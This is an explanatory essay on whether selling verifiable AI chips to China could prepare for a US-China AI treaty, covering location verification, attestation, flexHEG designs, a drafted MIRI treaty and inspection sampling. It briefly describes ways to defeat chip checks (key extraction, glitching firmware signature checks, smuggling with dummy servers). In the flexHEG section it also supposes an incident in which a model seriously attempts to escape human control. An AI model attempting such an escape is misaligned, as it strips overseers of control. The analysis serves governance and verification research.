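# Selling verifiable AI chips to China as preparation for an AI treaty

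## The argument for selling verifiable chips before a treaty exists

AI chips are processors designed for the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and officials, companies and researchers have argued ever since about which chips, if any, American firms should sell there. One idea in that debate involves verified chips, which are AI chips that can give someone other than their owner checkable evidence of where they are, how they are configured or what they compute. The US government could permit conditional sales, which go ahead only if the buyer accepts stated terms, and those terms could include verification.

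Several analysts expect that checks built for export control could later serve an international agreement on AI. If China bought chips with these checks, some of the equipment needed for a future treaty would already be running in Chinese data centres, and people on both sides would know how to use it. The opposing worry is that sales on American terms would make Beijing less willing to accept any check on its chips.

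### Why a treaty would need checks in advance

Two rivals who promise to limit AI development each need to know that the other is keeping the promise. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this the assurance dilemma. They illustrate it with an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if it posed intolerable risks, because China might not pause too.

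Inspectors cannot tell by walking through a data centre whether its chips are training AI models or only running them. Uranium's enrichment level shows whether it suits a reactor or a bomb, but a finished computation leaves no physical trace. The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development, points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them. A state that claims to be only running models therefore needs some way to support the claim. Draft agreements depend on this kind of check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training, and it relies on tracking chips and verifying their use to enforce the cap.

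*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a data centre that both sides had verified and could use for confidential checks. If governments started this work only after signing a treaty, they would spend its first years largely unable to tell whether anyone was obeying it.

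Waiting also makes verification a bigger job. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide it into finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and monitoring what known chips do. They argue that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the computing needed for a violation falls, because a small site looks much like any other building. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Marsh urges Washington to prepare for a deal within the next few years. Marsh argues that with delay, there are more chips to track down and China makes more of its own.

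### Licences, attestation and location checks

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Washington introduced these controls to keep a technological edge and to restrict military uses of AI, as Mulligan explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). But neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after it is exported, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that export controls depend on being able to check,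 after the sale, who uses the chips and for what, but do not themselves provide a way to check.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could fill part of the gap. These are functions built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) that report on or limit the chip's use. CNAS's examples include a licence that expires after a set amount of work and a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would keep buyers from assembling a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Off-chip verification relies instead on inspectors or on equipment placed around the chips.

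Most of the built-in checks rely on attestation, a statement about a chip's identity or state, signed with a secret key held in the chip. A checker sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number, together with a report on, for example, its firmware version, and sends the result back. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this chip produced the answer, and the random number prevents an owner from replaying an old one. Attestation depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access may be able to extract the key, and any buyer has that access.

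Location verification adds a clock. A server at a known place sends the challenge and measures how many milliseconds, t, pass before the signed reply arrives. No signal covers more than about 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, and this one has to travel out and back. The distance d in kilometres therefore satisfies

d ≤ 300 × t / 2 = 150 × t.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. Light in optical fibre moves at only about 200 km per millisecond, so a checker who assumes fibre all the way could tighten the limit to 1,000 km, but a chip with a radio or satellite link might be farther away than that. An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but making it look nearer than the speed of light allows would take a stolen key or a compromised server.

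Real networks make the bound much looser. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of data that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, via Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. The round trip takes about 110 milliseconds at fibre speed, so the formula would place the machine anywhere within about 16,600 km, which covers most of the planet. Checkers therefore need many servers close to the chips. In IAPS's trials with real network timings, the strict light-speed test seemed likely to often fail chips whose reported location was true, perhaps more than half the time.

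Location verification is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, and notes that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100 chip. But for a chip sold lawfully to China, only the country is easy to verify. Narrowing the chip's location to one city would require a nearby server in China, and even an exact location would not show whether the chip was training a forbidden model.

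### What early sales might leave behind

The case for selling first has three strands: hardware, habits and institutions.

The hardware part of the argument concerns the install base, which is all the chips of a given kind in use in a country at a given time. Security features take time to develop and even longer to spread, because owners replace chips gradually. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to protect such features adequately against tampering. It adds that governments need not use the features immediately, but could respond quickly to a new danger or agreement if they were already installed. On this view, selling chips on the condition that they include these features would give governments the option of using them later.

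Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement lets officials try out methods that a wider agreement could later use. A case they describe shows why practice helps. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with links to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that machines work and examine the stickers for tampering. Officials would rather learn that in a customs case than in the first year of a treaty. Data-centre operators would also get practice in keeping inventories and receiving visitors.

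A treaty could also reuse the institutions that check the chips. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit independent auditors, which it does not yet do, and to keep a central registry of chips. Marsh also wants a registry, which Washington could later open to international control or compare with a Chinese one. An auditor who reports to the Commerce Department could in principle report to a joint commission instead. Nuclear trade offers a precedent, since an international agency later took over American safeguards on exported material.

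### Who argues for it

Few writers make this argument specifically about China, and no prominent proposal sets it out in full. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers come closest in *Secure, Governable Chips*. They suggest that the US government reward chip firms for building in security features, including with a softer licensing policy for lower-risk customers in China. They also expect the features to help enforce future international agreements, but they do not connect the two ideas. They present sales to China as a way to fund research, and treaty enforcement as a later use of the results.

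Other papers make half of the argument. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses a proposed tamper-proof add-on for AI chips, suggests that checks on chips exported to untrusted countries may be among the technology's earliest uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) expects location checks to support international agreements over time, but those agreements would reserve advanced hardware for developers who meet safety standards. Proposals for conditional sales mostly concern buyers other than China. CNAS's later paper names the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* deals with "Tier 2" countries, a middle group that does not include China.

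People who favour selling chips to China tend to do so for reasons other than preparing for a treaty. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes allowing limited sales as long as the United States keeps about eight or nine times China's total computing power. This argument doesn't depend on verification inside the chip or on a treaty.

Opponents of early sales are easier to find than supporters. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for both compulsory location verification and a ban on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese entities. CNAS has also published a piece by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim whose title says that America should rent AI chips to China, not sell them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, another Washington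 think tank, combines verification research and a fully verifiable data centre with stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. This programme would lay the groundwork for a treaty without selling chips to China. Defenders of early sales therefore have to show what the sales would add to a domestic test site. The plausible answer is that Chinese operators would gain real experience of the checks on machines they depend on.

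Another objection is that selling chips could weaken China's incentive to negotiate, because a country with plenty of chips has less need for an agreement. Marsh reasons that a stronger American position gives China more reason to seek a deal, which would count against selling. But if China already wants a deal and the United States is reluctant, a stronger American position makes a deal less likely. Partly for that reason, Marsh leaves the question of export controls open.

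### Gatekeeping and containment

One fear is that the seller or its government alone will decide who gets chips, what inspectors check and who sees the results. Yao Xu and Li Chenyao raise it in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a commentary on a draft American rule for worldwide chip sales that BIS withdrew. They write that the United States is positioning itself as a "gatekeeper of global AI infrastructure" and that American checks inside foreign data centres directly challenge the host country's sovereignty. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise warns America's partners against entrusting their security to AI systems and hardware they do not control. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, who support hardware-enabled mechanisms, also call unilateral control a serious pitfall and would require several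 authorised parties to approve any change to the rules on a chip.

The other fear is that Beijing will come to see all chip verification as a tool of containment. A commentary by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) accused American policymakers of confusing export control with hardware surveillance. It was milder about trackers hidden in shipments, which it cited as evidence that Washington can enforce location rules without building surveillance into the chip, so Beijing may accept off-chip checks more readily. Earlier export controls add to the suspicion. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* says the Biden-era controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they must not rely on any other power in critical sectors. Buyers who share the suspicion could switch suppliers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the possibility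 that tracking requirements will make Huawei the more attractive supplier, although its chips lag in quality and volume.

A smooth sales programme would not remove either fear. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* observes that a mechanism can enforce one country's export controls without anyone abroad trusting it. In a treaty, though, both governments have to believe the evidence.

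### Four conditions

Early sales can prepare the way for a treaty only if four conditions hold. These conditions are the test for each of the seven cases that follow: two proposals, three episodes in American chip policy since 2025, and two older precedents, one from nuclear supply and one from American dealings with China in the 1990s.

- Enough verified chips must still be in use when talks begin. Chips last several years, by Phillips-Robins and Tan's account. If American firms sold a million a year and each worked for five years, the install base would never exceed five million, and it would be gone five years after sales stopped. Chips from other sources would still need separate checks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named owner.
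- The buyer's government must trust the mechanism, and the mechanism must produce the evidence that a treaty calls for. Proof that a chip has stayed in Shanghai does not help with a limit on training. IAPS places treaty verification among the hardest security problems, where attackers may spend very heavily and not mind being caught.
- Routines must carry over. Inspectors who are good at catching resale may have little practice at recognising a banned training run.
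- Control must be able to pass from the seller to a joint body. That includes the signing keys, the firmware updates, the servers that time the replies and the records of past checks. If only the manufacturer can change a chip's firmware, a joint commission will depend on the manufacturer, whatever the treaty provides.

The last condition conflicts with the seller's interest at the time of sale. An American official who fears cheating will want the United States to control the keys and the results, but each increase in American control gives Chinese officials another reason to refuse the chip.

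## The flexHEG proposal and its path from export compliance to treaty

A check that neither government controls alone could ease this conflict. One proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would use a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor to let an AI chip prove claims about its use. David "davidad" Dalrymple devised the original concept, and the British government's research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, all dated April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), contains the fullest published account of how verification built for export control could grow into treaty verification, presented as a sketch of possible events. James Petrie and Onni Aarne also wrote the second report, on engineering, and the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled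 Guarantees*.

### The processor and its enclosure

A flexHEG would seal an AI chip and its memory inside an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could observe the chip's work, encrypt the data and sign statements about what the chip had done. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public, so that a suspicious government can check it for hidden functions.

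As with ordinary attestation, the signatures can be trusted only if the key that produces them stays secret. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the key. The same circuit could also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a claim about one chip is of little use. Each guarantee processor would therefore attach a signed receipt to the results it passes on. Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to the same model. A guarantee processor further along adds up the receipts and signs a statement that the model took 9 units. It can then reduce this to "fewer than 10", and only the reduced statement has to leave the data centre. The system must avoid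 counting the same work twice. It must also catch computation that a developer disguises as training data, a problem that Petrie and colleagues consider open but probably solvable.

How soon such chips could exist depends on how manufacturers add the parts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares building them into new chips, fitting them to existing ones, and relying on new firmware or software alone. Building them in gives the best protection but takes the longest. The paper estimates one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years until the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started in December 2026 would complete the changeover between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

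Only the quicker methods could come close to the reports' target of large-scale deployment by 2027, but they are easier to defeat. For example, an attacker can disturb a chip's power supply at the moment the chip checks its firmware's signature, and an unprotected chip may then accept unauthorised firmware.

### Checking claims and enforcing rules

A flexHEG that only verifies lets other parties check whether its owner's claims are true, but the owner can still run anything. An owner who breaks a rule or stops sending evidence faces penalties outside the chip, such as an end to further sales. A flexHEG that also enforces rules would block forbidden work, for example a training run above an agreed size.

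Both the rules and the defences against newly discovered attacks need updating. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner regularly installed an authorised update, for example every three months. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could hold the power to authorise updates, and Petrie and Aarne add that an update might also change who must approve later ones. In principle, the Commerce Department could therefore hand its authority over the chips to a joint commission by signing one last update, and nobody would have to replace them.

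Compulsory updates are also the feature a buyer has most reason to fear, because whoever signs them can stop the chips. Petrie and colleagues argue that a device set up only to verify gives states no new coercive power. China could accept such a device more easily, but the device would reassure Washington less, because the evidence it provides could stop at any moment.

A treaty without enforcement on the chip therefore has to make cheating unattractive. In the reports' simple model, an agreement is stable if detection is quick enough to hold a cheat's chance of winning the AI race to 75%, governments see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. By a rough calculation, cheating and complying are about equally attractive at these limits. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and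 catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. Slower detection would raise the cheat's chance of winning and make cheating the better choice.

In Dalrymple's more ambitious original idea, chips would apply rules agreed among states without telling any authority where they were or who owned them. The first requirement Dalrymple listed in a talk on the concept was that owners could trust the device not to help anyone violate their confidentiality. Petrie and colleagues keep that aim but doubt that early versions could do without outside checks, because nobody could justify so much confidence in hardware before it had been widely used. They expect occasional physical inspections and a registry of owners and locations. Enforcing export controls would give officials practice at carrying out inspections and keeping a registry.

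### From commercial security to a treaty

The path begins with companies that want to protect their models from theft. Many already use confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts data so that even the data centre's operator cannot read it, and attests to its configuration. In April 2025 this did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips. Nvidia has since closed much of that gap with the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at CES 2026, which VentureBeat described as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with 72 AI chips and 36 conventional processors. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes further, calling for AI chips that protect models even from physical attacks on the hardware.

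Petrie and colleagues imagine early systems that build on such features. A modified network card would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers, and locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras would be used in place of the enclosure.

Export rules would then make good practice a requirement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which exempted 18 countries from most limits on AI chips and placed a large middle group, "tier 2", under partial restrictions. From 2026, approved companies that ran export-controlled models in tier 2 countries would have had to protect those models even from their own employees. The reports suggest that the US government could then require verifiable hardware in these data centres in exchange for wider sales. But in May 2025, a month after the reports' date, the Commerce Department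 announced that it would rescind the framework, so this step now needs a different rule.

If such a rule existed, most data centres in tier 2 countries might eventually have the equipment, and years of ordinary use would expose its faults. In this scenario, an incident then alarms governments. The first report's examples are a notable case of malicious use, the discovery that a new model has dangerous superhuman hacking abilities, and a serious attempt by a model to escape human control. Major governments decide to restrain their own AI industries, but each wants proof that the others are doing the same, perhaps that nobody is starting a training run above a set size without international approval.

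The governments have no time to design a system for the purpose, so they use the one that already exists. They install it first in the data centres of the leading AI companies and soon in others, in case those companies run secret projects elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues concede that governments could not fully trust the system, because no international body had watched the chips being made. They hope that its record in export compliance would make it acceptable as a stopgap.

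The stopgap allows time for a jointly reviewed successor. The manufacturer shares its design documents and source code, and experts from the other side question every design decision. They also take some components apart to check them against the documents. An international body registers all powerful AI chips and monitors the factories, and a new, internationally approved design gradually replaces the old one.

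Until the incident, nobody on this path has to believe in a treaty. AI companies want to protect their models and chip firms want markets, and those motives are enough to drive much of the technology's progress. The incident then has to persuade governments to accept a treaty, but it might make them less willing. A government that has just seen a model break into computer systems could decide that it doesn't want foreign hardware in its data centres.

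### Why China would be a further step

China was not in tier 2. When the incident came, the verification equipment would be running in countries such as India and Malaysia, while the training most important for a treaty to limit would be happening in the United States and China. Negotiators would have a tested design and people who knew how to use it, but few of the machines would be where that training was happening.

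Early sales to China are attractive because they would put verifiable chips where a treaty needs them. The flexHEG reports do not make that argument. Petrie and Aarne come closest when they say that retrofitted parts may matter most for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips, but they are discussing adding verification to chips a country already has, which is no reason to sell it more.

A path that works in a tier 2 country may fail in a rival one. In Malaysia the likely cheat is a smuggler or a dishonest employee, and seals and cameras may stop either. In China the cheat could be the state, which could keep a chip in a laboratory for years. Aarne and Petrie point out in the third report that verification cannot force anyone to comply and depends on threats such as blocking further sales. Blocking sales would matter less to a country that makes its own AI chips. Beijing's suspicion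 of American mechanisms would be another obstacle.

The best argument for selling to China anyway is probably that Chinese engineers could test the system. Aarne and Petrie want security researchers to be given randomly chosen devices to attack. Engineers who had spent years trying to break a flexHEG would judge it better than engineers who first saw one in a crisis. But such tests might need only a few hundred chips. A small number could even help a treaty directly. The third report suggests that governments short of flexHEG chips could reserve them for testing finished models, with results that both sides could verify. A joint laboratory could run these tests without any commercial sales.

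### Two proposals that tie exports to security

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report that Aarne co-wrote, argued that export controls had cost chip firms so much revenue that a promise of future access to export markets could finance the engineering of secure chips without public money.

CNAS proposed export licences that varied with the destination and the chip's security features, so that officials could rely on the mechanisms in easier settings before trying harder ones, such as exporting controlled chips to China. It did not want to start with China, even though the possible rewards included easier sales to some customers there. A simple operating licence in firmware would come first, then chips that show signs of tampering, and finally chips that resist it.

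For later international agreements, such as one on reporting computing power use, the report recommended coordinating with allies such as Britain and the European Union. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the operating licences, which leaves control on the seller's side.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes a narrower bargain. The diffusion framework let a company in a tier 2 country import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would cut the limit to 200 in less trusted countries and those with a high risk of smuggling, but keep the 1,700 limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate. A certified chip would have to either let the exporter and BIS check regularly that it had not moved to a forbidden destination, or become much less useful for work such as training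 advanced models, especially if it did move. It would also have to resist tampering or reveal it.

The bargain limits the damage if the certified features fail. Buyers who got around them could import no more chips than under the existing rule. Selling certified chips to a country that currently gets none would not have this safeguard. Burga explicitly rules out China and Russia, arguing that a determined state might defeat any such mechanism.

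Burga's proposal does not discuss treaties. BIS would grant and revoke the certificates, and exporters would report to BIS. Later negotiators could borrow the proposal's location checks and tests for tampering, but they would have to invent a way to share control. The limits Burga wanted to change were part of the diffusion framework, so the proposal would also need a new legal basis.

### What both governments would have to trust

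Aarne and Petrie doubt that a commercial product could earn the trust of both sides in a treaty. Chip firms design for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and they cut security testing short to beat their competitors to market. Buyers cannot easily tell. A firm may also integrate its security functions so tightly into its own products that other manufacturers cannot copy them.

One remedy is open review. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security processors, and governments could fund more of this work. An expert designer can still hide a weakness in a published design. The third report mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency had planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. Reviewers from the other side would therefore ask for the reason behind each design choice and suspect any that lacked a good one.

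A sufficiently suspicious government might accept only a design it had helped create. Aarne and Petrie think this is most likely for the enclosure. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a processor's logic meets its specification, but they have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

Governments that cannot work together could each supply a guarantee processor. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. An American backdoor would then be useless unless the Chinese processor had the same one. The mechanism that compares the results would still need protection, perhaps from two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. The duplication might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

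Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want a barrier that the other could not open. Selling American chips in American enclosures to China would be half of that arrangement. Aarne and Petrie would not have each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because the builder could hide a flaw in them and use it to restrict the other side's chips. An ordinary conditional sale would let the American side do this.

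### One device in a thousand

A trustworthy design helps only if the factory builds it. Aarne and Petrie propose having representatives of each bloc on site, cameras throughout, and machines that could make a different design only with an international representative's permission. Processors from each production line would go at random to testing laboratories. Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, to test whether the tamper response worked and image the chips in great detail.

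If inspectors examine a share p of all devices, and n devices are compromised, the chance of examining at least one compromised device is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If inspectors examine one device in a thousand and 1,000 are compromised, the chance that they examine at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (The report's footnote gives the right formula but mislabels it as the chance that inspectors pick none of the compromised devices.) The chance would be about 10% with 100 compromised devices and about 95% with 3,000. Treating these figures as the chance of detection assumes that inspectors recognise every compromised device they examine. If they missed half of them, the 63% would fall to about 39%.

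Sampling therefore suits a limit on training, because a cheater would need many compromised chips to break it. It offers little protection against the theft of a powerful model, because a single compromised device may be enough to steal one.

Chips sold before joint oversight of production lack even this assurance, because no Chinese representative would have watched the factory and no independent laboratory would have drawn a random sample. The seller would also have known which customer would get each chip. Aarne and Petrie want to assign devices to customers at random partly because a manufacturer could otherwise send altered chips to China and sound ones everywhere else, and sampling the sound ones would not reveal the alteration.

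Later inspections could recover part of what was lost. Experts could pick chips at random from Chinese data centres, take them apart and compare them with the manufacturer's documents, as planned for the emergency stage of the path. The same formula would apply if the inspectors, not the owner, chose the chips. But if they found an alteration after several years of use, they might not be able to tell whether the factory or the owner had made it.

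### Prototypes and funding

Little money has been available for building a flexHEG. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants from a $4.1 million round, including $1.23 million for Amodo Design, the largest, and $461,000 for TamperSec, which develops secure enclosures for AI hardware. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers a further $2 million to $10 million and mentions both American export controls and a possible treaty with China as uses for the mechanisms.

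In IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, who co-wrote the first flexHEG report, estimate that a mature prototype would cost more, around $30 million over three years. They doubt that industry would build the technology unaided, and say it certainly would not do so in time for the data centres now under construction. ARIA may not cover the cost either, since its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now centres on AI-enabled formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified.

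Joint control, in which several authorities must sign before a training run can start, is among the least developed parts of the proposal. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had built a prototype. Open questions include how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one does not answer.

Much of the experimental work of 2026 has taken place outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used sensors from Amodo Design to measure the current drawn by an Nvidia H200. Some of the recordings include training hidden within work that the operator had declared as serving users. A checker would have to detect this kind of cheating to enforce a limit on training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine five-second recordings and 680 in which someone tried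 to mislead the checker.

Another approach is to monitor a data centre's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device at the data centre's connection to the outside world that records a time-stamped fingerprint of all traffic, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the data. The owner must later show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. A later version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. Equipment already on the market could handle that rate, but the complete system is still a concept.

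These designs avoid the hardest problem in the flexHEG reports, because neither government has to trust a processor that the other one made. MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explicitly requires this, and its system would also work with existing chips. If such systems work, a treaty could cover ordinary Nvidia and Huawei chips without special hardware inside them, and there would be much less reason to sell China verifiable chips in advance. But the MIRI design depends on guards, access controls and inspectors who can confirm that the equipment is correctly wired. Conditional sales could still help by getting Chinese data centre operators used to inspections.

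## A drafted US-China agreement and what it would inherit from earlier sales

A treaty's requirements determine what it could reuse from earlier chip sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI wrote in November 2025, is a good test case because it contains a complete treaty text with numerical limits and deadlines. The treaty would halt work towards superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task), possibly for decades, and is far stricter than anything the US or Chinese government has proposed. A milder treaty might set higher limits, but inspectors would still have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

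### What the draft requires

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have ruled it out.

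Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, while 16 would need two years. The draft would therefore require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government had declared to a joint technical body.

Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them to declared facilities where necessary, and hand over a register of chip types, quantities, locations and, where available, serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Each government would then update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. An appendix allows more time for small clusters. Monitoring would start on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100s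 and reach those with more than 100 by day 100, but finding the smallest clusters would take about two years.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Normally, members could buy chips from one another and other countries could not buy any. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this part feasible today because few firms are involved. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

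Inspectors would check what the chips were doing inside the declared facilities. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, rerun work the operator had declared, and read reports from the chips. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

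A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions. Both governments would receive everything the technical body learned.

### What verified chips would make easier

| Step in the draft | Would verified chips already in China help? |
|---|---|
| Listing existing chips | Yes, for the chips sold, because the seller and buyer would have records of them |
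| Finding undeclared chips | Very little, because smuggled and Chinese-made chips would not be in those records |
| Tracking new chips | In part, because American exporters would have a working registry but Chinese factories would not |
| Checking what chips are doing | Only if the chips can report on their work as well as their location |
| Approving medium-sized training runs | No, because inspectors would have to examine code and data |
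| Restricting AI research | No, because the evidence would come mainly from interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |

For listing existing chips, sales records may be more useful than any function inside the chip. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain records as very useful for international verification, for clusters of every size down to 16 H100s. They rate firmware tracking as only somewhat useful, and only for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer. Existing chips lacked tracking firmware, and owners could decline to install it. A conditional sale could make the firmware compulsory, but a determined state could probably still defeat it.

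Chips that report on their work would help more. The draft relies on inspectors at first because Scher and colleagues do not consider on-chip checks ready. Drawing on CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, they expect it to take two to five years to develop checks that would withstand a capable state that feared being caught. Replacing the old chips with secure ones would then take about four years. Retrofitting the old chips might take only one or two years if inspectors already knew where they were. Chips sold before the agreement could supply that information, even if they reported only their location.

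Control of the chips would also have to pass to the joint bodies. One last signed update could transfer control of a flexHEG. For other chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that revoking the manufacturer's key might let a chosen verifier approve firmware instead. But Chinese officials would have to believe that no other American key still worked.

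The draft also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely. The council acts by consensus, so China could block any shutdown. If a chip had been sold with an off switch that only Washington controlled, China would have no such veto, and the chip would need a new arrangement to fit the treaty.

Sales also complicate a later treaty, since inspectors must account for each additional chip sold to China. A chip could still train models if its verification failed.

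### Checks that work on any chip

Like MIRI's system for checking existing chips, some other verification methods would make an early install base less valuable. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the American research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large AI projects. One uses functions built into chips, a second uses separate devices to intercept data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors to measure quantities such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

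Some versions of the outside equipment could be fitted to chips already in use, as with the flexHEG retrofits, but verification that relied on built-in functions might require governments to replace insecure chips.

Sensors could help check an operator's account of what its chips have done. The operator declares the work, and a small computing cluster that both sides have secured reruns samples of it to see whether the results match. The sensors are used to estimate the total amount of computing. If the estimate is 100 units but the declared work accounts for only 70, the operator has to explain the other 30. In principle, this works for chips of any make.

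Even checks inside the chip don't have to depend on American sales. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have introduced or announced confidential computing. If the Chinese government refused American security functions, it might accept Chinese ones, but the US government would then have to trust those functions.

The outside equipment is not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research progresses substantially. The strongest devices for intercepting data would need new hardware next to the chip, and the bookkeeping method has unsolved technical problems. On-chip checks might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

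Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. One is an earlier MIRI paper by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which lists up to a hundred measures. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Four include both on-chip and off-chip verification and the other four include neither, so none relies on the chip alone. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether checks that work on any chip could cover every case. But they are confident that, as a last resort, the operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point once they are in a known facility.

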